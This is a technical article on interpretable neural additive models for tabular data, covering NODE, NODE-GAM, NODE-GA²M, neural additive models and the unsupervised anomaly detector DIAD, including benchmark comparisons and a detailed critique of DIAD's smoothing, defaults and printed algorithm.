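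In his survey of these methods, Marton finds that only GradTree can learn both the features and the thresholds of hard, single-feature splits without restrictions on training. He leaves out DIAD, which gets the same kind of split by annealing both choices.

### Why NODE is still opaque

Popov and colleagues designed NODE for accuracy. With tuned settings, it beat CatBoost and XGBoost on four of six large datasets, and XGBoost won on the other two. But in Marton's later comparison on 19 mostly smaller datasets, NODE came last overall, behind GRANDE, CatBoost and XGBoost. NODE's predictions also can't be explained in a usable way, even though each of its parts is a small table.

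One reason is that its questions mix features. With the entmax weights above, a question would be whether 0.83 times the amount plus 0.17 times the hour exceeds some threshold. Such a sum makes sense only because NODE first rescales every feature to follow a normal distribution, and the result is hard to interpret for a payment. Real questions can involve many more features. NODE's scores start as random numbers between 0 and 1, and with 90 features entmax initially gives about half of them some weight. Training may reduce that number, but NODE has no annealing to bring it down to one.

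Even with one feature per question, a tree of depth six can combine six features, four more than a heatmap can show. Stacking trees in layers can increase this number, because each tree receives the original features and the outputs of all the trees in earlier layers. A tree in the second layer can use the outputs of six trees in the first, each of which uses six features, so its output can depend on 36 features. The tuned networks had between two and eight layers.

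On the Higgs physics dataset, Popov and colleagues shuffled the values of each input to see how much the errors increased. The most important inputs by this measure were the original features and the outputs of the early layers. The researchers also measured how much each tree contributed to the prediction, and the trees in the deep layers contributed most. An analyst who started with the largest contributions, as one would with an additive score, would therefore start with the trees furthest from the original features.

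NODE's prediction is an average over all its trees, so it is a sum of tree outputs. It would be a GAM if each tree, together with any earlier trees that feed into it, depended on only one feature, and a GA²M if each depended on at most two.

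## How a network of trees is kept additive

In *NODE-GAM*, Chang and colleagues turn NODE into a GAM with three changes. Each split in a tree uses a single feature, all the splits in a tree use the same feature, and a tree receives the outputs of earlier trees only if they use that feature too. A variant called NODE-GA²M allows each tree two features, and Chang and colleagues later built DIAD on this variant.

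### One feature per tree

All the questions in a NODE-GAM tree share one list of feature scores, F, whereas each question in a NODE tree has its own. Annealing the temperature T drives the weights G = entmax(F/T) to 1 for one feature and 0 for the rest.

Every split in the tree then tests the same feature, which makes the tree much weaker than a NODE tree. Six thresholds divide a line into only seven intervals, so with sharp splits a tree of depth six can use seven of its 64 leaves. Deep trees therefore have little advantage. Chang and colleagues list the best settings for nine medium-sized datasets, and on eight of them the best depth was two or four.

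Annealing takes up the first 4,000 steps of training. Chang and colleagues describe a linear fall in temperature, but their pseudo-code lowers it exponentially from 1 to 0.01 and then sets it to zero. On the exponential schedule, a feature that scores 1 higher than the next has all the weight after about 600 steps. If the top two features' scores differ by less than 0.02, they still share the weight until step 4,000, when the model gives all of it to the higher-scoring one.

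This mechanism was unnecessary in some of the best models. To make the trees more varied, Chang and colleagues limited each tree's choice of features to a random subset and tuned the size of the subset. On three of 15 datasets, the best NODE-GAM used subsets of one feature, so each tree got its feature at random.

### Gates between layers

NODE feeds the output of every tree into all later layers. If a tree about the amount received the output of a tree about the hour, it would depend on both. Chang and colleagues therefore put a gate on each link. For a tree i and a tree k in an earlier layer, the gate is the dot product of their feature weights:

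gᵢₖ = Gᵢ · Gₖ

Tree i then asks its questions about the number

zᵢ(x) = x · Gᵢ + Σₖ gᵢₖ hₖ(x) / Σₖ gᵢₖ

where hₖ(x) is the output of tree k. This is the tree's own feature plus a weighted average of the earlier outputs.

Suppose tree i has weights of 0.83 for the amount, 0.17 for the hour and 0 for the country. Of the two earlier trees, one has the same weights and the other has the weights for the amount and the hour swapped.

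| Earlier tree | Weights at T = 1 | Gate at T = 1 | Weights after annealing | Gate after annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| favours the amount | 0.83, 0.17, 0 | 0.83² + 0.17² = 0.72 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| favours the hour | 0.17, 0.83, 0 | 2 × 0.83 × 0.17 = 0.28 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |

At first, both links are partly open, and the hour affects tree i through the tree's own weights as well as through the links. After annealing, tree i depends only on the amount. Every other tree in every layer also depends on a single feature, since it receives only that feature and the outputs of trees that use it. The model's output is a weighted sum of all the trees, so the model is a GAM. This is exactly true only once annealing has finished, so a plot drawn from a half-trained network would be an approximation.

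Even when each tree has only one feature, stacking layers lets a single test describe a more complicated set of values. Let x be the amount after rescaling, and suppose an earlier tree outputs −1 if x is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. If a later tree tests whether x plus this output exceeds 0.2, that one test cuts the range of x in three places. The result is "yes" between 0.2 and 0.5, "no" between 0.5 and 1.2, and "yes" again above 1.2.

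The average in the formula gives equal weight to all earlier trees with the right feature. In an attention variant, the later tree learns which of them to use. It has an adjustable score Aᵢₖ for each earlier tree, and the weights are

aᵢₖ = gᵢₖ · entmax(log gᵢ + Aᵢ)ₖ

If a gate is 0, its logarithm is minus infinity, so that tree gets no weight however high its score is. Two matching trees with scores of 1 and 0 get weights of 0.83 and 0.17. A full table of these scores would hold about 890,000 numbers for the last layer of a network with three layers of 667 trees. Chang and colleagues instead build the table as the product of two narrow matrices, which hold only 32,000 numbers at the default width of 16. The attention variant was the better choice on all six of their large datasets, both with single features and with pairs, and on about half of the medium-sized ones.

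### Trees with two features

A NODE-GA²M tree has two lists of scores, so it chooses two features and alternates its tests between them. In the first layer, a tree of depth six tests each feature three times, which divides the heatmap into a grid of up to 16 cells.

Two trees may exchange outputs only if they have chosen the same pair, in either order. If G¹ and G² are the two sets of weights, the gate is

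gᵢₖ = min( (G¹ᵢ · G¹ₖ)(G²ᵢ · G²ₖ) + (G¹ᵢ · G²ₖ)(G²ᵢ · G¹ₖ), 1 )

The first product compares the features in the same order and the second in the opposite order. After annealing, the gate works like this:

| Later tree | Earlier tree | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| amount, hour | amount, hour | 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 |
| amount, hour | hour, amount | 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 |
| amount, hour | amount, country | 1 × 0 + 0 × 0 = 0 |
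| amount, hour | amount, amount | 1 × 0 + 1 × 0 = 0 |
| amount, amount | amount, amount | 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2, capped at 1 |

The third link must be closed because it would add the country to a tree that uses only the amount and the hour. Leaving the fourth open would be harmless, since the earlier tree adds no new feature, but the formula also closes it.

### From trees to plots

Chang and colleagues recover each curve of a GAM by subtraction, which takes 24 queries for the hour feature, one for each value. Subtraction can't separate a curve from the heatmaps that share its feature.

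For NODE-GA²M, each tree's features are known, so the trees are instead grouped by feature or pair and each group's weighted outputs are added up. If only trees 12 and 40 select the amount and the hour, and their output weights are 0.6 and −0.2, the heatmap for that pair is 0.6h₁₂ − 0.2h₄₀, where h₁₂ and h₄₀ are the trees' outputs. A tree that selects the same feature twice contributes to that feature's curve. The last step is to purify the heatmaps.

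NODE-GA²M learns which pairs to use along with the rest of the model, so it needs no separate ranking step like the EBM's FAST. It can't have more terms than trees, which limits it on Epsilon, a dataset with 2,000 features and almost two million possible pairs, for which the best model had 4,000 trees. With few features the limit has no effect. The term counts for the bicycle-rental and intensive-care models suggest that both included every pair, so selection by gradient descent doesn't necessarily give an analyst fewer plots to read.

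### What additivity cost in 2021

Chang and colleagues tested their models on eight medium-sized datasets, with about 5,000 to 285,000 records, and six large ones with at least 500,000. On the medium-sized datasets, all the GAMs were about equally accurate. The AUCs of NODE-GAM, the EBM and the spline differed by at most one point on all six classification tasks. The two models with pairwise terms, NODE-GA²M and the EBM, also performed similarly, and both had a better average rank than NODE, XGBoost and random forests, which don't restrict interactions.

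The models differed more on the six large datasets. The spline ran out of memory on five of them, and the EBM could not run on Epsilon. On the five where the EBM ran, NODE-GAM's error was 0.5% lower on average. With feature pairs included, the average improvement was 3.6%, ranging from a slight loss on Click, an advertising dataset, to 7.3% on Higgs.

Part of that lead may come from the number of feature pairs each model could use. Chang and colleagues seem to have limited the EBM to 64 pairs on the large datasets, whereas NODE-GA²M had 2,000 trees on Higgs, whose 28 features form 378 pairs. They also report that NODE-GA²M consistently beats the EBM even with default settings, but in their results for Click its error rate was higher, at 33.3% against the EBM's 33.0%.

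The price of additivity itself is easiest to see by comparing NODE-GAM and NODE-GA²M with NODE, which has the same kind of trees and no restriction:

| Dataset | Measure | One feature per tree | Two features per tree | NODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bikeshare | root mean squared error | 100.7 | 49.8 | 36.2 |
| Higgs | error rate | 29.7% | 25.7% | 21.0% |
| Year | mean squared error | 85.1 | 79.6 | 76.2 |
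| Epsilon | error rate | 10.4% | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| MIMIC-II | AUC (higher is better) | 83.2% | 84.6% | 84.3% |

Bikeshare counts bicycle rentals per hour in Washington, D.C. Allowing pairs of features to interact closes 79% of the gap between the single-feature model and NODE, mainly because the effect of the hour depends on the type of day. Rentals peak at about 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. on working days, when people commute, but between 10 a.m. and 3 p.m. on other days. A single curve for the hour averages the two patterns. On Higgs, a physics dataset, pairs close less than half of the gap, which suggests that interactions of three or more features matter. On Epsilon and MIMIC-II, requiring the model to be additive barely reduces performance.

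Leaving out pairs can also distort the remaining curves. On Bikeshare, the curves of all three single-feature models show rentals rising as the temperature falls below about 11°C. The purified curve from NODE-GA²M has no such rise, which Chang and colleagues find more plausible because people are unlikely to cycle more in the cold.

A recent test on Bikeshare found that pairs reduced the error, but it did not reproduce the advantage over the EBM. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, ran both models without tuning and measured errors of 100.2 for NODE-GAM, 57.6 for NODE-GA²M and 49.4 for an EBM with pairs. Koike had also removed NODE-GAM's usual rescaling of the features, which may explain part of the difference from the 49.8 reported in 2021.

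### Pre-training on unlabelled records

Gradient descent allows a network to be pretrained on unlabelled records. Chang and colleagues hid 15% of the values in each table and trained a NODE-GAM to reconstruct the features, with one output for each feature. The outputs share the same trees but weight them differently, so each reconstruction is still a sum of single-feature curves. The researchers then replaced the output weights with new ones for the real task, trained only those for 500 steps, and then trained the whole network.

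They tested this with between 0.5% and 10% of the labels. Pre-training improved NODE-GAM on every dataset except Income, and the largest gain was 6% in relative AUC, on MIMIC-II. The pre-trained model beat the EBM on only three of six datasets, by up to 10% on Churn, a dataset of telecom customers, so pre-training doesn't reliably make up for a shortage of labels. But an EBM can't use unlabelled records in this way, because it has no trained layers to carry over from one task to another.

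### One small network per feature

*Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020) describes a simpler way to build a GAM that gradient descent can train. Each feature has its own small neural network, and the model adds up the outputs. Because each network receives only one feature, the model needs no gates or annealing, and its plots are exact from the first step of training.

The curves tend to be smooth. A standard network consists of ReLU units, each of which outputs zero up to some point and a straight line beyond it. To see how well such a network could follow jumps, Agarwal and colleagues gave it 100 evenly spaced values, each with its own random probability of a "yes". Even after 10,000 passes over the data, a network of 1,024 ReLU units had learned only a fairly smooth curve. They therefore designed a new unit, ExU, which computes

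h(x) = f( eʷ (x − b) )

Here f is a capped ReLU. Because w is in the exponent, a value of 4 gives a slope of about 55, and a small change in w can produce a steep jump. ExU networks followed the random values much better. This tests only flexibility, because following noise is useless in practice, and Agarwal and colleagues needed strong regularisation to prevent it on real data. On MIMIC-II, the ExU curves were jumpier than the ReLU curves, but both models had an AUC of about 83%, so accuracy is little help in deciding which curves to believe.

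Agarwal and colleagues train between 2 and 100 copies of a neural additive model and average them. They also overlay the copies' curves so a reader can see where they diverge, which is often where data is scarce. A single NODE-GAM lacks this useful feature, but training many copies multiplies the computation. Chang and colleagues compared the two approaches on three datasets, and NODE-GAM outperformed a single neural additive model on all three. On MIMIC-II, for example, NODE-GAM had an AUC of 83.2%, compared with 82.4% for a single neural additive model and 83.0% for an average of several. These differences are smaller than the variation between test splits.

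In Agarwal and colleagues' own tests, the neural additive model was about as accurate as the EBM. Both had an error of about 0.56 on California house prices, compared with 0.49 for an unrestricted neural network.

This design scales poorly to feature pairs because each pair needs its own network. Agarwal and colleagues left pairs out. In *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions*, Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues (2026) calculate that a model with 500 features and all their pairs would need 850 million parameters in 125,250 networks. They could not run such a model on more than 100 features, even on a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. NODE-GA²M scales better because its number of trees is fixed. With 2,000 trees and 500 features, its lists of feature scores contain 2 million numbers.

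Sharing parts between features makes the model smaller. In a neural basis model, one network produces a set of basic curves, and each feature's curve is a weighted mixture of them. When the model includes all pairs of features, this cuts the number of parameters from 850 million to 25 million, but the computer has to run the shared network once per pair, which takes over ten times as many operations as before. Zhang, Barr and Paisley (2024), in *Gaussian Process Neural Additive Models*, fix the basic curves in advance as 100 cosine waves, so training only has to find their weights. Their model for a bicycle-rental dataset has 801 parameters, compared with 54,000 for a neural additive model. For ordinary regression and classification, the loss of their model has a single minimum, so the result doesn't depend on a random starting point. The plots of both kinds of model are exact.

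### Additive networks in 2026

Kishimoto and colleagues solve the problem of pairs the way NODE-GAM does. They fix the number of curves and heatmaps in advance, and annealed entmax selects the inputs to each small network during the first 4,000 training steps. The inputs then stay fixed, so the plots are exact. With 500 curves and 500 heatmaps, a model with 500 features has 7.5 million parameters.

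They tested this on six datasets with between 561 and 5,000 features. On each, their best model with pairs was more accurate than NODE-GA²M, by margins ranging from less than a tenth of a point on Epsilon to almost eight points on ISOLET, a set of spoken letters. Plain logistic regression beat all the additive models with curves on Epsilon and one other dataset. They also acknowledge that their method has little advantage below 100 features. An analyst would still have up to 1,000 plots to read, and accuracy usually fell when the models were limited to 50 curves and 50 heatmaps.

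Koike objects that the heatmaps of an EBM or a NODE-GA²M are too complicated, with irregular contours that a practitioner can't compare with what is known about the subject. Koike's model, BAM, also chooses features by annealing, but it limits each term to a single smooth hill or valley over two features. With 15 terms, BAM's error on Bikeshare was 66.0, compared with 57.6 for NODE-GA²M and 100.2 for NODE-GAM. The results depended on the random starting point, so Koike trained each model ten times and kept the one with the lowest training loss. One likely cause of this dependence is that annealing can commit a term to the wrong features early on.

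In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) return to splines and train them by back-propagation. Each feature gets straight-line and cubic splines with 4, 16 and 64 knots, and each pairwise term combines products of the two features' splines. Adding these together gives an exact curve for each feature and an exact heatmap for each pair. On TALENT, a benchmark of 300 tables, the model ranked 11th of 29 in regression and 7th of 32 in classification, against competitors that included opaque models.

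Dimitriadis and colleagues also removed a region from the middle of the training data and tested the model there. On 18 of 22 datasets, it lost less accuracy than LightGBM, although two datasets account for over 60% of the average difference. They also found curves and heatmaps with pronounced features in regions with no training records. This matters for anomaly detection because an unusual record may fall in such a region. The plot shows exactly how the model would score it, but no data supports that part of the plot.

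Another way to reduce the number of heatmaps is to give a feature several curves. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) describes a model with one curve for the hour on working days and another for days off. On a bicycle-rental dataset, this closed 83% of the gap in error between a GAM and a GA²M. In a 25-person study, participants answered questions more accurately from these plots than from heatmaps. The score is still an exact sum of one value per feature, as long as the reader picks the right curve. But changing the hour can also move the temperature onto a different curve, and the plot for the hour can only mark where that happens. The method uses an opaque model to help find the conditions for switching curves and fits the curves by boosting, so it is not an additive network that back-propagation could train for another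 purpose.

Xiong, Sinha and Zhang's *Neural Additive Experts* plots a band for each feature instead of an exact curve. Each feature has several small networks, called experts, and a gate weights them using all the features, so the amount's contribution to the score can depend on the hour and the country. For each value of a feature, the band runs from the lowest expert output to the highest. The contribution always lies within the band, but the plot alone doesn't show where.

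A penalty on disagreement between the experts narrows the band. Xiong and colleagues measure additivity as the share of the variation in a feature's contribution that its own value explains, averaged over the features. These are their results for Californian house prices:

| Penalty | Additivity | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.451 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.451 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.458 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.515 |
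| 100 | 1.00 | 0.582 |

With a weak penalty, the model is almost as accurate as XGBoost, an opaque model that had an error of 0.443 on the same data. A penalty of 100 shrinks each band to a single curve but makes the model less accurate than NODE-GAM, which had an error of 0.558. NODE-GA²M reached 0.476 with exact plots. With the eight features in this dataset, an analyst can choose between eight plots with bands and up to 36 exact plots, and the errors differ by about 5%.

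## Training the additive detector DIAD without labels

Fitting NODE-GA²M normally requires labels. DIAD keeps its trees but replaces the labels with random points scattered evenly over the range of every feature. Chang and colleagues count how many real records and how many random points reach each leaf, then adjust the splits so that some leaves capture sparse regions, which contain many random points but few records.

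### One training step

Each step uses a batch of records, 2,048 by default:

1. Rescale every feature so that its minimum is −1 and its maximum is 1.
2. Draw random points uniformly between −1 and 1 on every feature.
3. Pass the records and the random points through the soft trees. In each tree, a record divides a weight of 1 among the leaves.
4. For each leaf, add up the weights of the records, and separately those of the random points.
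5. Add a constant δ, 50 by default, to both counts in every leaf.
6. Divide each count by its total over the tree. The random points give the leaf's share of the volume, V, and the records give its share of the data, D.
7. Compute the loss L = −Σ V²/D over all the leaves of all the trees.
8. Adjust the splits by one step of gradient descent, using the Adam optimiser.
9. Move each leaf's value a tenth of the way towards its current sparsity V/D, after rescaling the sparsity to lie between −1 and 1.

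Minimising this loss maximises the variance of sparsity, which is also PIDForest's objective.

Gradient descent learns each tree's choice of features, its thresholds and the widths of its soft splits. The leaf values come from counting and don't appear in their own tree's part of the loss, though they can affect later trees that receive that tree's output.

PIDForest computes a leaf's volume exactly by multiplying the lengths of its intervals. Exact volumes are harder to compute in an oblivious tree. A tree of depth four has 16 leaves and tests each of its two features twice, so some leaves require contradictory answers, such as an amount below €100 and above €200. In the first layer, only nine of the 16 leaves can receive any points once the splits are sharp. In later layers, a test can also involve the outputs of earlier trees, so one leaf may cover several separate patches. Estimating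 volume by counting random points avoids working out these shapes.

The limit of two features per tree makes it practical to estimate a leaf's volume from random points. A leaf that takes half the range of each of ten features has 1/1,024 of the volume, so about two of 2,048 random points would land in it. With two features, it would have a quarter of the volume and receive about 512 points, however many other columns the table has.

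The sparsity of a leaf varies from batch to batch, so step 9 moves the leaf's value only a tenth of the way towards the new estimate. The value becomes a running average in which recent batches count most, and after 20 steps only 12% of the old value remains. If the errors in different batches are independent, averaging reduces the typical error by more than three quarters.

The anomaly score of a record is the sum of the values of the leaves it reaches, one per tree. Gopalan and colleagues use the maximum instead, which isn't additive and so couldn't be divided into plots of single features and pairs. With a sum, many slightly raised values can outweigh a few high ones. For example, a record's score rises by 100 if it reaches leaves with a sparsity of 11 instead of 1 in each of ten trees.
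Another record gains 120 by reaching leaves with a sparsity of 1.6 instead of 1 in each of 200 trees, so it ranks higher although no single feature or pair makes it stand out.

### A batch of 2,048 patients

In the blood pressure example from the section on sparse regions, the scale runs from 0 to 400 and 0.1% of patients are above 300, so a batch of 2,048 contains about two such patients. Chang and colleagues don't give the number of random points. If it is also 2,048, about 512 of them are above 300. For simplicity, the tree in this example has a single sharp split and two leaves.

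| | Above 300 | 300 or below |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2 | 2,046 |
| Random points | 512 | 1,536 |
| Sparsity without smoothing | 256 | 0.75 |
| Patients + 50 | 52 | 2,096 |
| Random points + 50 | 562 | 1,586 |
| V | 26.2% | 73.8% |
| D | 2.4% | 97.6% |
| Sparsity with smoothing | 10.8 | 0.76 |
| V²/D with smoothing | 2.83 | 0.56 |

This tree contributes −3.39 to the loss. Without smoothing it would contribute −64.6.

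### What smoothing buys and hides

Adding a constant δ to the counts prevents division by zero. A δ of 1 would be enough for that, but Chang and colleagues found they needed around 50 to 100 to make the model ignore leaves with small counts. The next table shows the sparsity of the leaf above 300 for different numbers of patients in it, always with 512 random points.

| Patients above 300 | No smoothing | δ = 10 | δ = 50 |
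|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | undefined | 52.2 | 11.2 |
| 2 | 256 | 43.5 | 10.8 |
| 20 | 25.6 | 17.4 | 8.0 |
| 200 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

The main benefit of smoothing is that chance differences between batches barely affect the loss. If 0.1% of patients are above 300, about one batch in eight contains none of them, while others contain three or four. The unsmoothed sparsity is 512 with one such patient and 128 with four. With a δ of 50, it stays between 10.4 and 11.2 for zero to four such patients.

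The drawback is that DIAD's scores barely differ between rare and very rare readings. A reading that occurs in 1% of patients scores 8.0, one that occurs in 0.1% scores 10.8, and one that never occurs scores 11.2.

Smoothing also hides small empty regions. A leaf that restricts each of two features to a tenth of its range has 1% of the volume and receives about 20 random points. Even if the leaf contains no records, its smoothed sparsity is only 70/50 = 1.4. DIAD is therefore much better at finding anomalies in large empty regions than in a narrow gap between two groups of normal records.

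The strength of smoothing depends on the batch size. With the same data and split, but 512 patients and 512 random points in a batch, the leaf above 300 would have a sparsity of about 3.5.

### Where a threshold settles

Let s₁ be the sparsity on one side of a threshold and s₂ the lower sparsity on the other. A small move of the threshold that transfers a share dV of the volume and a share dD of the data to the sparser side changes the loss by

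dL = −(s₁ − s₂) · (2dV − (s₁ + s₂)dD)

The loss falls as long as dV/dD is greater than (s₁ + s₂)/2. Training therefore tends to move the threshold towards the bulk of the data until the sparsity at the threshold equals the average sparsity of the two sides. In the blood pressure example, this average is 5.8, so lowering the threshold reduces the loss if it adds more than 5.8 random points for each additional patient. Without smoothing, the average would be 128, and the threshold would move away from almost any patient.

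Under this rule, the sparsity of a yes-or-no feature, such as an attribute in the celebrity dataset, depends on where the threshold falls between the two answers. After rescaling, every record has a value of −1 or 1, but the random points lie anywhere in between. Moving the threshold towards the more common answer therefore gives the rarer answer's side more volume without adding any records to it. Suppose 1% of records have a "yes". With the threshold at 0, the "yes" side has half the volume and a smoothed sparsity of about 15. With the threshold at −0.9, it has 95% of the volume and a sparsity of about 28. PIDForest avoids this by giving each answer half the range. DIAD's published algorithm has no such step, so the weight of a rare "yes" can depend on where training leaves the threshold.

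### Why the splits have to become sharp

DIAD anneals its splits because, as Chang and colleagues found, soft ones make the leaves too similar for this objective.

For example, suppose the two extreme patients in the batch have a reading of 360, everyone else has 120, and the split starts with a width of 1. On the scale from −1 to 1, a threshold of 300 is at 0.5 and a reading of 120 is at −0.4. The sparsities below include smoothing.

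| Temperature | Weight of each 120 reading in the upper leaf | Sparsity above 300 | Sparsity below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.6 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.9% | 8.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 10.8 | 0.76 |

At a temperature of 1, the 2,046 ordinary patients add a total weight of about 406 to a leaf that should contain two people, so the leaf hardly looks sparse. This affects a supervised tree less because gradient descent can adjust the leaf values to fit the labels, whereas DIAD's leaf values are tied to the counts.

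The temperature falls linearly from 1 to 0.1 over the first 1,000 of 2,000 training steps. As the paper describes it, the soft functions then become hard ones, so back-propagation can no longer change the features or the thresholds. The second half of training would therefore update only the leaf values.

The learning rate, which controls the size of each step, rises from 0 to 0.001 over the same 1,000 steps, reaching its full value just as the splits become hard. Adam usually moves a number by at most about the learning rate in one step, so a threshold can move about 0.5 in total before the splits become hard, or a quarter of the feature's range. If the schedule works as described, a tree's random starting point must considerably influence where its splits end up.

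### Keeping 900 trees different

DIAD's loss adds up the variance of each tree separately, so if a split on blood pressure has the highest variance, all 900 trees could reduce the loss by making that split. Boosting makes such repetition less likely because each tree corrects the errors of the trees before it.

Chang and colleagues use two kinds of randomness to prevent this. First, each tree may use only a random 40% of the features. With ten features, each tree gets four, which form six of the 45 possible pairs, so any given pair is available to about 120 of the 900 trees (13%). This also helps pairs with a moderate variance get selected, because some trees will have no better pair available. The 500 features of the Census dataset form 124,750 pairs, so 900 trees can cover less than 1% of them.

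The other is per-tree dropout, which randomly switches each tree's contribution to the loss on or off at each step. Because every step uses a different batch, the trees learn from different records. The default rate is 0.75, but the paper doesn't make clear whether this is the chance that a tree is skipped or kept. An average tree would learn from about 250 of the 1,000 batches with soft splits if 0.75 is the chance of being skipped, or about 750 if it is the chance of being kept.

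### Default settings and sensitivity tests

Without labels there is normally no way to tell which settings work best, so the defaults matter more than in supervised learning. Chang and colleagues use the same ones for all their unsupervised tests:

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Records per batch | 2,048 |
| Training steps | 2,000 |
| Learning rate | 0.001, after 1,000 steps of warm-up |
| Layers | 3 |
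| Trees per layer | 300 |
| Tree depth | 4 |
| Links between layers | attention variant, width 12 |
| Smoothing δ | 50 |
| Update rate of leaf values | 0.1 |
| Features available to each tree | 40% |
| Per-tree dropout | 0.75 |
| Temperature | 1 to 0.1 over 1,000 steps |

They then varied eight of these settings on 14 datasets, with four random seeds each, leaving out four other datasets, including Census, because some of the settings could not run on them. The average AUC stayed between 82% and 84% except when the model had only 50 trees per layer or when δ was 10 or less. The δ result fits the large swings in sparsity that weak smoothing allows.

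The average combines opposite trends for large and small datasets. On the three datasets with over 100,000 records, DIAD did better with smaller batches, more layers and shallower trees, while the reverse was true on the six with fewer than 10,000. An analyst can count records without labels, so dataset size could be a useful guide to choosing these settings, although three large datasets are not much evidence. The smallest dataset, Vowels, has only about 1,000 records, fewer than the default batch size, and the paper doesn't explain how DIAD fills the rest of the batch.

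Labels probably influenced the choice of default settings. The researchers report that 2,000 steps work well across their datasets and that a large δ is important, and they could hardly have judged either without comparing AUCs, which require labels. Someone who uses DIAD on a very different table can't assume that the same settings will work as well.

### What Proposition 1 proves about noise

Chang and colleagues show in Proposition 1 that splits on uniform noise produce no variance in large samples. They conclude that DIAD is more likely to split on non-uniform features.

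The proof uses a single cut at a point l on a feature that is uniform between 0 and 1. The left side has volume l. The number of the n records that fall there follows a binomial distribution, so the fraction D of records there has mean l and variance l(1 − l)/n. The variance goes to zero as n grows, so D approaches l and the sparsity l/D approaches 1.

One can also calculate how quickly this happens. For a single cut, the variance of sparsity is exactly

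Var(s) = (l − D)² / (D(1 − D))

and its average is about 1/n, wherever the cut is. That is 0.01 for the samples of 100 records that PIDForest typically uses, and 0.0005 for a batch of 2,048. Estimating the volume from 2,048 random points roughly doubles the second figure to 0.001. The blood pressure split has a variance of 2.4 even after smoothing, so chance alone is very unlikely to make uniform noise look better. A tree can choose the luckiest of many cuts, which the proof doesn't consider, but smoothing makes lucky cuts at the edge of the range less attractive.

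The proposition applies to both PIDForest's objective and DIAD's. DIAD's larger batches may be one reason it was more robust to added noise. With 50 uniform noise features added to Thyroid, DIAD's AUC fell by 5 points and PIDForest's by 12, though PIDForest's was still higher.

Real noise is seldom uniform. Measurement errors, for example, often follow a bell curve. In a table of 10,000 rows, the extremes of such a feature lie nearly four standard deviations from the mean on each side. The region more than two standard deviations above the mean has 24% of the range but only 2.3% of the records, so its unsmoothed sparsity is over 10. With smoothing, a cut there has a variance of about 1.0. This is less than half that of the blood pressure split but about a thousand times that of uniform noise, and it doesn't shrink towards zero as the number of records grows. DIAD will therefore split on a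 purely random bell-shaped column, and the records in its tails will look anomalous. Chang and colleagues added uniform noise in their tests, which is the one case the proposition covers, so the tests can't show how large this problem is.

A feature that is uniform on its own can still be useful in combination with another, like either answer in the pump table. PIDForest can miss such a pair because it chooses one split at a time. DIAD's loss evaluates all the leaves of a tree together, so it rewards a tree that tests both answers for isolating the two nearly empty combinations. In a batch of 2,048, that tree's variance would be about 4.7. Gradient descent can find the combination only if the tree gives both features some weight while its choices are still soft.

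### Where the printed algorithm goes wrong

Chang and colleagues' Algorithm 1 swaps the roles given in the paper's text, where the random points measure volume and the records measure the share of data. A detector that follows this pseudo-code literally will work backwards. The leaf above 300 would have a sparsity of 52/562 = 0.09 and the other leaf 2,096/1,586 = 1.3, so ordinary patients would score higher than extreme ones. Training would also look for crowded regions instead of empty ones. This must be a printing error, since such a detector would be unlikely to reach the AUCs of over 90% that the paper reports on several datasets.

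Google's patent application for the method agrees with the text. An examiner's decision from January 2026, which Prosecution Insights' *Interpretable Anomaly Detection By Generalized Additive Models With Neural Decision Trees* reproduces, restates the claims. They describe drawing inputs uniformly from the space of possible inputs, counting those in a leaf and adjusting the count by a constant, and they define sparsity as a ratio between the leaf's volume and its percentage of the data. (The examiner provisionally rejected the claims as obvious and cited PIDForest's random samples as a precedent for the uniform ones, although PIDForest samples real records.)

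Algorithm 1 also divides V² by a quantity P that the paper never defines. The text makes it clear that this should be D.

The rescaling formula contains a subtler mistake. Later trees add the outputs of earlier ones to features that lie between −1 and 1, and a sparsity in the hundreds would swamp those features. Chang and colleagues therefore want the sparsities to lie between −1 and 1 too, and they give the formula

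s = 2ŝ / (max ŝ − min ŝ) − 1

where ŝ is the sparsity V/D. This leaves out the minimum, which the numerator should subtract from ŝ. The leaves of the blood pressure tree, with sparsities of 10.8 and 0.76, get values of 1.15 and −0.85 instead of 1 and −1. That is harmless, but a tree on a noise feature might have sparsities of 1.05 and 0.95, and the formula turns these into 20 and 18. The error adds the same amount to every leaf of a tree, so it doesn't change the ranking within that tree, but values of 18 and 20 would swamp the features in the next layer.

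Even the correct formula can change the final ranking. Chang and colleagues write that linear scaling preserves the order of the records because the score is a sum, but this is true only if all the trees share the same scale. Suppose patient X has an extreme blood pressure, patient Y has an ordinary one, and the model also contains two trees that split on noise. Each tree is rescaled separately here, with the minimum subtracted:

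| Tree | Sparsity, X | Sparsity, Y | Rescaled, X | Rescaled, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 10.8 | 0.76 | 1 | −1 |
| First noise feature | 0.95 | 1.05 | −1 | 1 |
| Second noise feature | 0.95 | 1.05 | −1 | 1 |
| Sum | 12.7 | 2.9 | −1 | 1 |

Patient X ranks first before rescaling and last afterwards, because separate scales give a tree that has found nothing as much influence as one that has found a nearly empty region. Separate scales would therefore undo part of Proposition 1's protection against noise, especially as some trees may have only noise features to choose from. The formula in the text takes the maximum and minimum over leaves, which suggests a separate scale for each tree. Algorithm 1 doesn't specify what they are taken over, so a single scale for the whole model is also possible.

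The paper reports sparsities "up to 100s" in one passage and up to 10,000 in another. With a batch of 2,048, a δ of 50 and 16 leaves per tree, no leaf can have a sparsity above 57, however many random points there are. Values above 57 must come from other settings or from counts without smoothing.

Algorithm 1 rescales features within each batch, although the text defines volume by the overall minimum and maximum. The difference matters when extreme values are rare. If the blood pressure readings in a batch range from 0 to 300, a threshold of 0.5 would correspond to 225 instead of 300.

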